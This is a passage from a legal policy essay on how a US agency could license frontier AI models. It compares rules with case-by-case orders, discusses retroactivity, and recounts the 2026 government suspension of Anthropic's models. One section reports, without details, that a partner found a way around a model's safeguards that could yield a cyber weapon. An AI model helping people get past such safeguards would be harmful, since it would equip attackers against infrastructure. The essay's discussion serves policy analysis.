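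A rule can also be challenged long after it is issued. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 had joined a lawsuit in 2021 against a 2011 rule capping the fees banks charge merchants for debit card payments. The general time limit for suing the government is six years, which most appeals courts had counted from the date of the rule. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limit runs from when the rule first injured the challenger. The truck stop could therefore sue, even though retailers' groups had challenged the same rule and lost in 2014. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that such lawsuits now effectively have no time limit.

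The truck stop complained that the rule was too lenient toward banks, although the rule did not regulate the truck stop itself. A water utility founded in 2035 might similarly challenge a 2028 licensing rule for allowing dangerous models to be licensed, if the utility could show that the rule had injured it.

Congress can largely prevent this. Many statutes count the time limit for a challenge from the date the agency issues the rule, and the broadcaster in *Storer* had only 60 days to file. A frontier AI statute could include a similar limit. However old the rule, a developer facing a penalty could still argue that the agency never had the power to make it.

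### What a valid rule settles

Once the agency has gone to this trouble, it doesn't have to argue the same point with every applicant. *Storer* is the leading example. The broadcasting statute required the FCC to give applicants a "full hearing" before refusing a license. The FCC adopted a rule that nobody could hold more than five television stations, and on the same day it dismissed, without a hearing, Storer's application for a sixth. Storer argued that it was entitled to show why a sixth station would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that Congress had not meant the FCC to waste time on applications that gave no valid reason for a hearing.

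The FCC's rule was only partly mechanical. Owning more than five stations always counted as too much concentration. With five or fewer, the FCC looked at the facts of each case, such as the size of the areas served and the competition there. The frontier AI agency could copy this design by always treating a gap of 20 points or more as material uplift and weighing the evidence when the gap is smaller. It could then refuse to license the model with an 18-point gap and some alarming attacks.

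In *Federal Power Commission v. Texaco Inc.* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to natural gas. The commission had adopted a rule against contracts with certain clauses that raised the price automatically, because it found that one new contract could set off increases across a wide area, with no relation to the producers' costs. Two producers that had commented on the rule then applied for certificates using contracts with forbidden clauses, and the commission rejected both applications without a hearing. An appeals court said that the rule was valid as policy but could not take away the hearing that the statute required. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the commission would otherwise have to defend the same policy in one case after another.

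In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court applied the idea to disability benefits. Vocational experts used to testify at hearings about what jobs a claimant could still do. The government replaced much of that testimony with a published grid that used a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience to determine whether they were disabled. Under the grid, Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, was not disabled. An appeals court said the government had to identify specific jobs that she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the number of jobs in the national economy doesn't vary from claimant to claimant. The government still had to assess Campbell's own abilities at her hearing.

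The same division would apply to Applicant A. The rule settles that a gap of 20 points is material, but not whether A's model really produced a gap of 22 or whether the testers ran the exercise properly. With a 15-point margin of error, A's lawyers could dispute the result at length, so the agency should also write into the rule that the measured gap counts regardless of the margin of error. If the licensing statute doesn't guarantee a hearing, the agency gains less from the rule, but it still avoids justifying the 20-point figure again in each order.

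The Court allowed this in *Storer* and *Texaco* on the condition that applicants who failed the rule could ask for a waiver, and would get a hearing if they gave reasons that, if true, would justify the waiver. A federal appeals court read the two cases this way in *Sun Oil Company v. Federal Power Commission*, but Sun Oil had not asked for a waiver. Nor had the remaining gas producer in *Texaco*. The government's grid in *Heckler* likewise let claimants show that it didn't fit them. A rule with a waiver provision is much easier to defend, although the Supreme Court said in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981) that it had never held that every such rule needs one.

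An applicant might ask for a waiver of the rule because it will offer its model only to verified security staff at water utilities. If true, that bears directly on the risk, and the agency would have to give the request a serious answer. An applicant that only repeats objections from the comment period would probably get a short refusal. The agency must grant waivers sparingly, however. If it grants them to half of all applicants, it will again be deciding case by case, and will also have to explain why each exception does not apply to the next developer.

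### How long rules take

The formal waits alone come to about ten months for a major rule with a 60-day comment period:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| OIRA review of the proposal | up to 90 |
| Public comment | 60 |
| OIRA review of the final rule | up to 90 |
| Delay before a major rule takes effect | 60 |
| Total | up to 300 |

This leaves out the time the agency spends designing the exercise, writing the proposal and answering comments.

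The Paperwork Reduction Act can add further delay. An agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but OMB's regulations treat any set of questions in a generally applicable rule as meeting that threshold. Mark and Scher estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, but their total omits the 60-day final review they list as the last step. Including it brings the maximum to 268 days. When the questions are part of a proposed rule, much of this process runs alongside the rulemaking, so the full delay matters more when the agency wants to change its questions without amending the rule.

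Real rules have usually taken much longer than 300 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found an average of more than seven years for 58 standards that the federal workplace-safety agency had issued since 1981. Neither figure is an average for federal rules in general, because the first comes from a small set of rules that GAO chose as case studies and the second covers only one agency.

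Administrative lawyers disagree about how much of this delay the procedure causes. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that strict judicial review, White House review and required analyses had made rulemaking so slow and expensive that agencies avoided it. Instead, he argued, they left outdated rules in place or made policy by less formal means. His argument became known as the ossification thesis.

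Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Most of the requirements that McGarity blamed for ossification came in the second half of that period, so if he was right, the department should have started issuing fewer rules and taking longer over them. The study found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), Pierce replied that the department issues few of the expensive and controversial rules that the thesis mainly concerns. Data on finished rules also omit rules that an agency never attempted.

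Pierce's reply seems persuasive for a first frontier AI criterion, which would be expensive, controversial and new. The Yackees' findings are more encouraging for later changes. Once the exercise exists and has survived a lawsuit, a proposal to lower the threshold from 20 points to 15 might be more like an experienced department's routine work.

Rulemaking could be slow even before agencies faced most of the procedures that McGarity complained about. The FCC proposed its station limits in August 1948 and adopted them without significant changes in November 1953, though it had stopped authorizing new television stations for much of that time.

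### Models that change faster than rules

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At this rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold in 12 months and a hundredfold in 24.

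Over the 300 days in the table, time horizons would grow nearly sevenfold. If the best model could handle an 8-hour task when the draft went to OIRA, its successors would handle tasks of more than 50 hours by the time the rule took effect. At the same rate, time horizons would grow about ten-thousandfold over the four-year average in GAO's sample, though extrapolating that far is unreliable.

How much this hurts a criterion depends on what the criterion measures. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours might cover no models when the agency proposes it and nearly every new model a year after it takes effect, including models that pose little danger. The 20-point test is less affected, because a model that helps novices break into a water system does the same harm whether or not it is the best model that year. More models will fail the test as they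 improve, but those are the models the test is meant to catch.

The weak point of the 20-point test is that the rule doesn't specify whether the comparison group, the teams without the model, can use other models already on the market. Suppose they can, and better products raise their success rate from 10% to 70%. A new model that gets its teams to 85% then passes because the gap is only 15 points, although it is far more useful to attackers than Applicant A's model, which failed when 32% of its teams succeeded. If the agency instead bars the comparison group from using any AI, almost every new model fails, including those that add nothing to what attackers can already buy. Either choice could look sensible when the agency proposes the rule but turn out to be wrong two years later.

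The agency can't tell from METR's figure when that will happen. The figure comes largely from software tasks, and a model that handles tasks ten times as long doesn't necessarily make attacks ten times as likely to succeed. The trend could also slow down or speed up. Still, it suggests the agency should expect to revise the exercise soon after adopting it. Revision is slow too, because an agency generally has to amend a rule by the same procedure it used to make it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Until the rule is amended, the old test binds both the agency and the developers.

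### Faster routes and their risks

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Mark and Scher point to *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), in which the D.C. Circuit accepted a good-cause claim for rules that revoked the certificates of pilots considered security risks. The government had issued the rules in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Another court accepted a good-cause claim during the gasoline shortage of the 1970s.

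Agencies also lose cases over the good cause exception. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit said the exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". It threw out a rule that let truck engine makers pay a penalty instead of meeting an emissions limit, because the only emergency was one manufacturer's failure to prepare. A district court later struck down the federal mask requirement for travelers, partly because the government had not shown good cause. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO finding that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice, but that figure covers every ground for skipping notice, not just this one.

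The frontier AI agency would have a fair claim if tests showed that a model due for release in three weeks could do something new and dangerous that no existing criterion covered. The speed of AI development alone would be a weak basis for the claim, because it would apply to every rule the agency made, and Congress presumably knew about it when it wrote the statute.

An agency that has good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and then replaces it with a permanent rule after inviting comments. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), a text-based decision that Wildermuth discusses, the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had started this way because the interim documents had contained everything the APA requires in a notice. The permanent rule may therefore survive even if the agency's claim of good cause was weak. A developer denied a license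 under the interim rule could still challenge that denial.

With a direct final rule, the agency announces that a change will take effect on a certain date unless it receives a significant objection, in which case it withdraws the rule and starts the ordinary process. This would work for replacing outdated software in the simulated network, but not for the 20-point line, because at least one developer would object.

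The APA also exempts rules from notice and comment to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. Mark and Scher think AI licensing might qualify, but courts have been wary of extending the foreign affairs exemption to every subject with an international aspect. Some courts ask whether public rulemaking would provoke clearly undesirable international consequences. A rule about which foreign governments can use a model might meet that test, but a rule about licensing models for sale in the United States would be less likely to, even if foreign competition was one of the reasons for it.

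### The proposal to exempt AI licensing

Mark and Scher don't think an agency can rely on these exceptions. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the APA, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act, because algorithms, model designs and safety techniques could all change before a rule is finished. The agency could then test a new generation of models in March and publish a new threshold in April. Read literally, their proposal would also remove the usual basis for court review. But their argument about delay supports only an exemption from the APA's rulemaking procedure, and they insist elsewhere that licensing criteria must not be arbitrary or capricious.

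If court review stays, dropping the comment period could lose more time than it saves. In the running example, outside statisticians noticed the 15-point margin of error. Without a comment period, the agency might first learn of the problem from a developer's lawsuit in May. Its April explanation would not address the problem, *Chenery I* would prevent the government's lawyers from supplying a new justification, and the court could block the threshold while the case went on. It might be worse if the error instead let a dangerous model slip under the threshold, because the developer would have no reason to complain and the water utilities would have had no chance to comment.

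The proposal also fits poorly with Mark and Scher's own analysis of free speech. They expect courts to treat licensing as a restraint on speech if the First Amendment protects AI models. Licensing that restrains speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. Skipping notice and comment would help the agency act promptly, but a threshold that it can change from month to month without warning is harder to defend as a clear standard.

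These objections apply mainly to losing the comment period, which accounts for 60 of the 300 days, while OIRA's two reviews account for up to 180. OIRA does useful work, such as catching conflicts with other agencies, but since *Slaughter* the president has other ways to control a commission. Congress could exempt the criteria from OIRA review and the paperwork rules but keep the comment period, perhaps with a deadline for the agency to finish. The formal waits would then fall to 120 days. At METR's rate, time horizons would roughly double in that time, instead of growing nearly sevenfold over 300 days.

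## Developing criteria through individual license decisions

A rule takes months even without OIRA's reviews, and *Chenery II* lets an agency start deciding applications before it has one. The agency then develops its definition of material uplift through the reasons it gives for its decisions, much as courts developed the law of negligence case by case.

### How an order becomes a precedent

A developer applies by submitting its model and its own safety tests. Agency staff run their exercise, and the developer can see and dispute the results. All of this goes into the record, the evidence on which the agency must base its decision. The agency then finds the facts, explains why they do or do not amount to material uplift, and issues an order. When the next developer applies, its lawyers will argue that its model resembles the ones the agency licensed and differs from the ones it refused.

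The law guarantees only part of this. If the licensing statute calls for a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the APA's formal procedures apply. The agency must then tell the applicant which facts and legal points are at issue, let the applicant present evidence, decide on the record alone, and give findings and reasons on every material issue. Without those words, the APA requires little more than a brief statement of the grounds for a refusal, and it requires no statement for a grant. This gap matters because an unexplained grant is almost useless to later applicants. The Freedom of Information Act also bars an agency from using an unpublished order as precedent against an applicant who had no notice of it.

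An agency must also apply its reasons consistently across cases or explain why it hasn't. The FCC refused to renew the license of a Florida radio station because its owners had produced rigged television quiz shows, but it renewed the licenses of NBC, the network that broadcast such shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back and required the FCC to explain why the differences between the station's owners and NBC mattered to the purposes of the broadcasting statute, rather than just list them.

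### Three decisions on material uplift

Applicant A's case comes first. The agency refuses the license because A's model found the flaw in the water-pump software and untrained testers could run its attack code. It adopts no numerical threshold and says only that the two facts together amount to material uplift. The criterion is now:

> A model gives material uplift if it finds an unknown flaw in infrastructure software and writes attack code that people without security training can run.

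Nobody knows yet whether either fact would be enough alone. Applicant B's model also finds unknown flaws, but untrained people can do little with them: 6 of 50 untrained teams succeed with the model and 5 without it. Expert teams need an average of 17 days with the model and 20 without. The agency grants the license. It explains that the flaw mattered in A's case because untrained people could exploit it, while experts can already find such flaws and B's model saves them only 15% of their time. That adds a limit:

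> A model that finds unknown flaws does not give material uplift if only experts can exploit them and the model saves the experts little time.

Applicant C's model is no more useful to untrained people than B's, but it cuts the experts' time from 20 days to 2. C points to B's license and argues that its model, too, helps only experts. Under *Melody Music* the agency cannot just reply that 2 is less than 17. It has to connect the difference to the purpose of the statute, and it can. A team that needs two days can attack ten water systems in the time it used to spend on one, so the same number of attackers could do far more damage. The agency lets C offer the model only to vetted security staff. After three decisions the criterion is:

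> A model gives material uplift if it lets people without security training exploit an unknown flaw in infrastructure software, or if it lets experts attack many more systems in the same time. A 15% time saving is too small, but 90% is enough.

This is better than the 20-point rule in one respect, because that rule would have licensed C's model without conditions if the standard exercise used only untrained teams. The agency also needed each criterion to decide the case before it, so the orders should survive even the Sixth Circuit's demanding approach in *Brown-Forman*. But a developer whose model halves the experts' time can't tell how the agency would rule, and no decision covers a model that helps untrained people exploit flaws that are already public.

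### The case for starting with orders

An agency that wrote a rule before seeing C's model might never have thought to measure experts' time. An agency that decides individual applications works from what real models did in its own tests, and it can correct those tests between applicants. It can also wait until an application requires it to decide whether the comparison teams may use AI products already on the market.

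Deciding licenses individually also limits the legal effect of mistakes. If the agency tested only a few expert teams and misjudged how much time B's model saves, the error affects only B's license. The agency can test more teams for the next applicant and explain why its view changed, whereas a mistaken rule would bind every developer until the agency amended it. The physical consequences may still be large, because no later order can recover the model's weights if B has released them for download.

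*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency that would work largely in this way. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and impose temporary restrictions. These would lapse unless it issued a full written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof. Rasser says 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run.

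Some of the expertise exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has done more than 40 evaluations. But Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, which is few people and little money for an agency that would have to defend every decision in court.

### Few applicants and secret evidence

Case-by-case lawmaking works best with many cases, and frontier AI would produce few. According to Rasser, the Center has agreements to test unreleased models from five developers. If each applied for two licenses a year, the agency would issue ten orders, and only some of them would concern attacks on infrastructure. Models would improve so much over that year that the tenth might have little in common with the first. The agency's concern about untrained attackers would probably still be relevant by then,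 but its measurements of A's model would not be.

Some of the ten cases might produce no precedent. A developer that expects a refusal will often accept conditions privately so it can release its model sooner, and the agency needn't explain in such a settlement what it thought the statute required.

Much of the evidence is also too sensitive to publish. The agency can't describe an unpatched flaw in pump software, and A will want to keep details of its model from competitors. If the agency withholds too much, B will learn that A's model gave material uplift but not why. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export regulators have handled a similar problem for decades by publishing thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. The licensing agency could likewise publish the 17-day and 20-day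 figures and its reasoning, but withhold the attack itself.

The decision in A's case would also affect people who are not parties to it. Water utilities would suffer the attacks, B will face the precedent, and A's customers may have built products on its earlier models. The APA lets interested persons appear in an agency proceeding as far as its orderly conduct permits, and the agency could invite written arguments, as the labor board did in *Excelsior*. But these people would first need to know about the application, and developers usually keep unreleased models secret.

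The hardest problem may be that the technology under review keeps changing. De Mooy argues that risk increasingly comes from systems of interacting AI agents that share data and tools, rather than from any single model. An order about one model's hacking skill would be a poor guide to a system of a thousand agents. The agency could also easily distinguish the order in later cases, since it can almost always point to something new about a model. *Melody Music* constrains the agency only as far as judges are willing to question whether the difference matters.

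### When the presidency changes hands

An agency can also reverse its orders quickly. The best-known example is the National Labor Relations Board, which has made nearly all its policy through orders. The Board was created in 1935 but did not issue its first major substantive rule, on bargaining units in hospitals, until 1989.

The Board has repeatedly changed its mind about whether graduate students who teach or do research for their universities are "employees" under the labor statute and can therefore unionize. In *New York University* (2000), under President Clinton, it decided that they were. In *Brown University* (2004), under President George W. Bush, it decided by three votes to two that they were not. In *Columbia University* (2016), under President Obama, it decided again that they were. Congress had not changed the definition of "employee", and the students were doing much the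 same work. New York University signed a contract with its students' union after the first decision and refused to negotiate another after the second.

In President Trump's first term, several unions withdrew their petitions so that the Board would have no case in which to overrule *Columbia*. The Board then proposed a rule in September 2019, but it had not finished the rule when Trump left office, and it withdrew the proposal in March 2021. The slow pace of rulemaking had made *Columbia* harder to reverse. AI developers couldn't use the unions' tactic against a licensing agency, because they would need a license to release anything.

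Staggered terms used to slow such reversals a little. Labor board members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and the statute let the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. But on June 29, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Trump had dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts counted the FTC's power to decide cases in-house as executive power, and a commission that grants licenses would have the same kind of power. As Hickman and colleagues report, the D.C. Circuit had already upheld Trump's removal of a labor board member, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

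A new president could therefore dismiss every commissioner who supported the order against Applicant A. Once the Senate confirmed replacements, the commission could announce the opposite policy in the next case, as long as it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons.

The risk to individual decisions is probably worse. A commissioner voting on C's application would know that the president could dismiss anyone who voted the wrong way. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that Congress has given such agencies legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and that the president can now effectively exercise them all. The president also controls who writes the rules, but a general rule is harder to aim at one company. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the ban on private communications in formal adjudications covers the president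 and White House staff, but that ban would not prevent a dismissal after the vote. Written reasons would offer some protection, because even a commission under pressure would have to explain why C's model differed from B's, and a court could read the explanation.

Three weeks after *Slaughter*, Rasser wanted fixed and staggered terms to shield the new agency from politics. Such terms no longer prevent removal if the agency issues binding orders. Congress may have more room to protect a separate body that only tests models and reports the results. Roberts distinguished law enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", but he didn't decide how far the exception for those powers goes.

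### The shutdown of June 2026

The executive branch tried a form of case-by-case control in 2026, mostly without published reasons. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally capable in cybersecurity, which raised fears that attackers would use it. On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to "trusted partners", whom the government would help select. The order disclaimed any mandatory license and created no enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it to sue over a mishandled review.

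Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), said that until further notice Anthropic needed "an individually-validated license" to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

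The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. According to the statement, the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, and other public models could find them too.

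On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards" without elaborating. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 and that access began to return on July 1. The return began 19 days after the first letter, or 18 by Rasser's count, which ends on June 30.

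### Whether the APA applied

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says he cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that certain countries' military-intelligence services will obtain an item. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

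The APA mostly did not apply. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, export-control functions "shall not be subject to" the APA's definitions, its procedures for rules and adjudications, or its provisions on court review, with two exceptions for penalties. Congress had thus already exempted the department from notice and comment, although Rozenshtein writes that it uses these letters to avoid the delay of that procedure. The exemption also meant that Lutnick didn't need to compile a record, hold a hearing or explain himself, and that nobody could challenge the letter in court as arbitrary under the APA.

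People can still sue the department for exceeding its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did so on June 23. Its argument is serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code, so calling access an export is a stretch. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. But a victory for Legion would settle only what counts as an export, not how dangerous a model must be before the government can restrict it.

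In a separate dispute, the government had to produce a record to justify its actions. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic sued. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's submissions and wrote, "The record is slim." She found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

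In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license but not what it would have to prove to get one. The June 26 letter then removed the license requirement for some users instead of granting a license, so it did not set any criteria either.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's case left even less of a written record. The company had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the change. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. Because OpenAI received a request rather than a public order, it had no decision to appeal and the next developer had none to cite.

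The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls worked as an implicit threat to other developers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to agreeing in July testimony to a House committee. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026).

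Kessler also defended the June letter, saying the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He added that an is-informed letter did not require the review by other departments that a license application gets. When a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, he answered that more regulation does not mean more national security. Kessler may be right about the evaluation, but the government has not published it, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's account.

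In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but it declined to publish the document, so developers outside the process cannot read the criteria for which models it covers. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organizations had early access to restricted models and that the government had not published how it chose those organizations.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing AI, reached much the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress. It complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It considered this worse than formal licensing, which would at least provide public reasons and a chance to appeal. But the Center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review,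 while Cato wants a narrower system confined to significant risks.

Cato goes too far in concluding from the episode that companies refusing the government's tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Sacks, its offense was refusing to withdraw the model afterwards. That is arguably more worrying for developers, because taking part in the voluntary tests did not protect Anthropic.

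### What a formal proceeding would have added

In a formal adjudication, the government would have had to put its case in writing. Anthropic would have seen the evidence about the technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and could have responded with its own evidence that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. The agency would then have had to decide whether a model can give material uplift by exposing flaws that people already know about, which the orders on A, B and C leave open. It would also have had to decide whether help counts as uplift when a rival's product offers the same help, which is the comparison problem that the 20-point rule raised. OpenAI could have used the answer when it was preparing GPT-5.6, but it could learn from the letters only that Lutnick considered some unnamed safeguards appropriate.

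A formal proceeding would still have allowed a fast response. The APA normally requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency suspends a license, but not when public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency could have cut off access on June 12 and heard Anthropic's objections the following week, with security-cleared lawyers examining any classified evidence. Congress would have to provide for these procedures in the licensing statute, since informal adjudication requires much less. An exemption like the one for export controls, or the one Mark and Scher propose for AI licensing, would remove even the APA's minimum requirements.

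## Applying a new criterion to a pending application

Applicant C had already paid to train its model when the agency first decided that saving experts' time could amount to material uplift. This is normal when an agency sets a criterion by order, because it has to apply some reading of the statute to the applicant in front of it, even if that reading is new. A rule, by contrast, normally governs only what happens after it takes effect.

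### Why rules look forward

The leading case on rules is the Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the government changed how it calculated local wages when it set limits on Medicare payments to hospitals. A district court struck the change down in 1983 because the government had skipped notice and comment. After going through notice and comment, the government reissued the same rule in November 1984 and backdated it to cover 15 months from July 1981. Seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million.

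The justices unanimously rejected the backdating. They held that an agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power, and that Congress had not done so in the Medicare statute. The government argued that the hospitals had known about the rule since 1981. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a separate opinion that accepting this argument would let agencies ignore the APA's procedures and reissue a rule, backdated, whenever they lost in court.

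If a court vacated the 20-point rule because the agency skipped the comment period, the agency could adopt the rule again. But it could not backdate it to penalize a developer that had released a licensed model with a 22-point gap while no valid rule was in force.

*Bowen* protects pending applicants less than it may seem to. Scalia pointed out that a rule can apply only to the future and still upset plans that people made under the old law, as when a new tax applies to future income from a trust set up years ago. He called this "secondary" retroactivity and thought the APA allows it unless it is unreasonable, for example because it makes worthless a large investment that someone made in reliance on the earlier rule.

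A licensing rule that takes effect in January and covers every unlicensed model would apply to a developer that finished training in December. *Bowen* probably wouldn't block the rule, because it regulates future releases. In *Storer*, the FCC dismissed a pending application under a rule it had adopted the same day. The developer would have to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily by ignoring the money already spent.

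### When an order can reach back

Under *Chenery II*, a court weighs the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct against the harm of a result that defeats the statute or offends principles of law and fairness. If the second harm is greater, the court lets the agency's order stand.

That test gives judges little to work with. Judge McGowan (1972), in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board*, broke it down for the D.C. Circuit into five considerations:

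1. whether this is the first case to raise the issue;
2. whether the new standard departs abruptly from settled practice or fills a gap in unsettled law;
3. how far the party relied on the old standard;
4. how heavy a burden the retroactive order imposes;
5. how strongly the statute calls for applying the new standard anyway.

The case began with a 1966 strike at a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Dallas. The company hired permanent replacements. Under the labor board's settled position, an employer could treat a replaced striker like any other job applicant, so the company filled 242 vacancies after the strike through newspaper advertisements and employment agencies. In 1968, the board decided in *Laidlaw* that employers must offer such vacancies to former strikers. It then ordered the Dallas company to give its strikers back pay for vacancies that had arisen before *Laidlaw*.

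McGowan refused to enforce most of that back pay. The company had followed an explicit Board policy on its lawyers' advice, and it offered the strikers jobs soon after the policy changed. There was also no evidence that it had discriminated against them. But a Supreme Court decision in December 1967 was a sign that the policy might change, so the Board could still consider back pay for vacancies after January 15, 1968. McGowan also wrote that courts have no overriding duty to defer to the agency on how to strike this balance.

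The first factor may count for less in licensing. Laidlaw itself had to pay back wages. Courts treat the first case differently partly because a party who persuades a tribunal to change the law should benefit from the change. But when a licensing agency adopts a stricter criterion, its own staff will often have proposed it, so there is no rival litigant to reward.

An agency can also adopt a new standard without applying it to the party in the current case. In *Beneli v NLRB*, the Ninth Circuit let the labor board apply a new standard only to later cases, although the court found that the first factor favored applying it immediately. The frontier AI agency could likewise exempt Applicant C from the new criterion, but under Justice Fortas's reasoning in *Wyman-Gordon*, it would have to defend the criterion again when applying it to another applicant.

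### A presumption against retroactive policy

As a Tenth Circuit judge, Neil Gorsuch took a stricter view in *De Niz Robles v. Lynch* (2015). One provision of immigration law seemed to let the Attorney General grant Alfonzo De Niz Robles residency even though he had entered the country illegally more than once, but another seemed to require him to spend ten years abroad first. In 2005 the Tenth Circuit held that the Attorney General could grant residency in such cases, and De Niz Robles applied in reliance on that decision.

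While De Niz Robles waited, the immigration appeals board adopted the opposite reading of the statute in someone else's case. The Tenth Circuit later had to accept that reading, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even one they had already interpreted differently. In 2013 the board applied its reading to De Niz Robles. If he had known about it in 2007, he could have left the country then and been two years from eligibility when the court ruled, instead of facing the full ten-year wait.

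Gorsuch started from the premise that legislation normally governs the future and court decisions normally apply to the past. He reasoned that the more an agency acts like a legislator, the stronger the case for limiting its decision to future conduct. An agency that replaces a court's reading of a statute with its own policy acts very much like a legislator, so he presumed that the policy applied only to the future unless Congress had clearly said otherwise. He reasoned that otherwise agencies could evade *Bowen* by making policy in orders. He reached the same result by weighing the factors.

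This exact situation should not recur, because *Loper Bright* ended the deference that let agencies displace court rulings in this way. A developer could still argue that the reasoning covers an agency that Congress expressly told to define "adequate safeguards", since that agency would also be making policy with delegated legislative power. That argument is reasonable, but Gorsuch accepted that *Chenery II* allows some new standards to apply retroactively, and a new agency could often cite the reasons given in that case.

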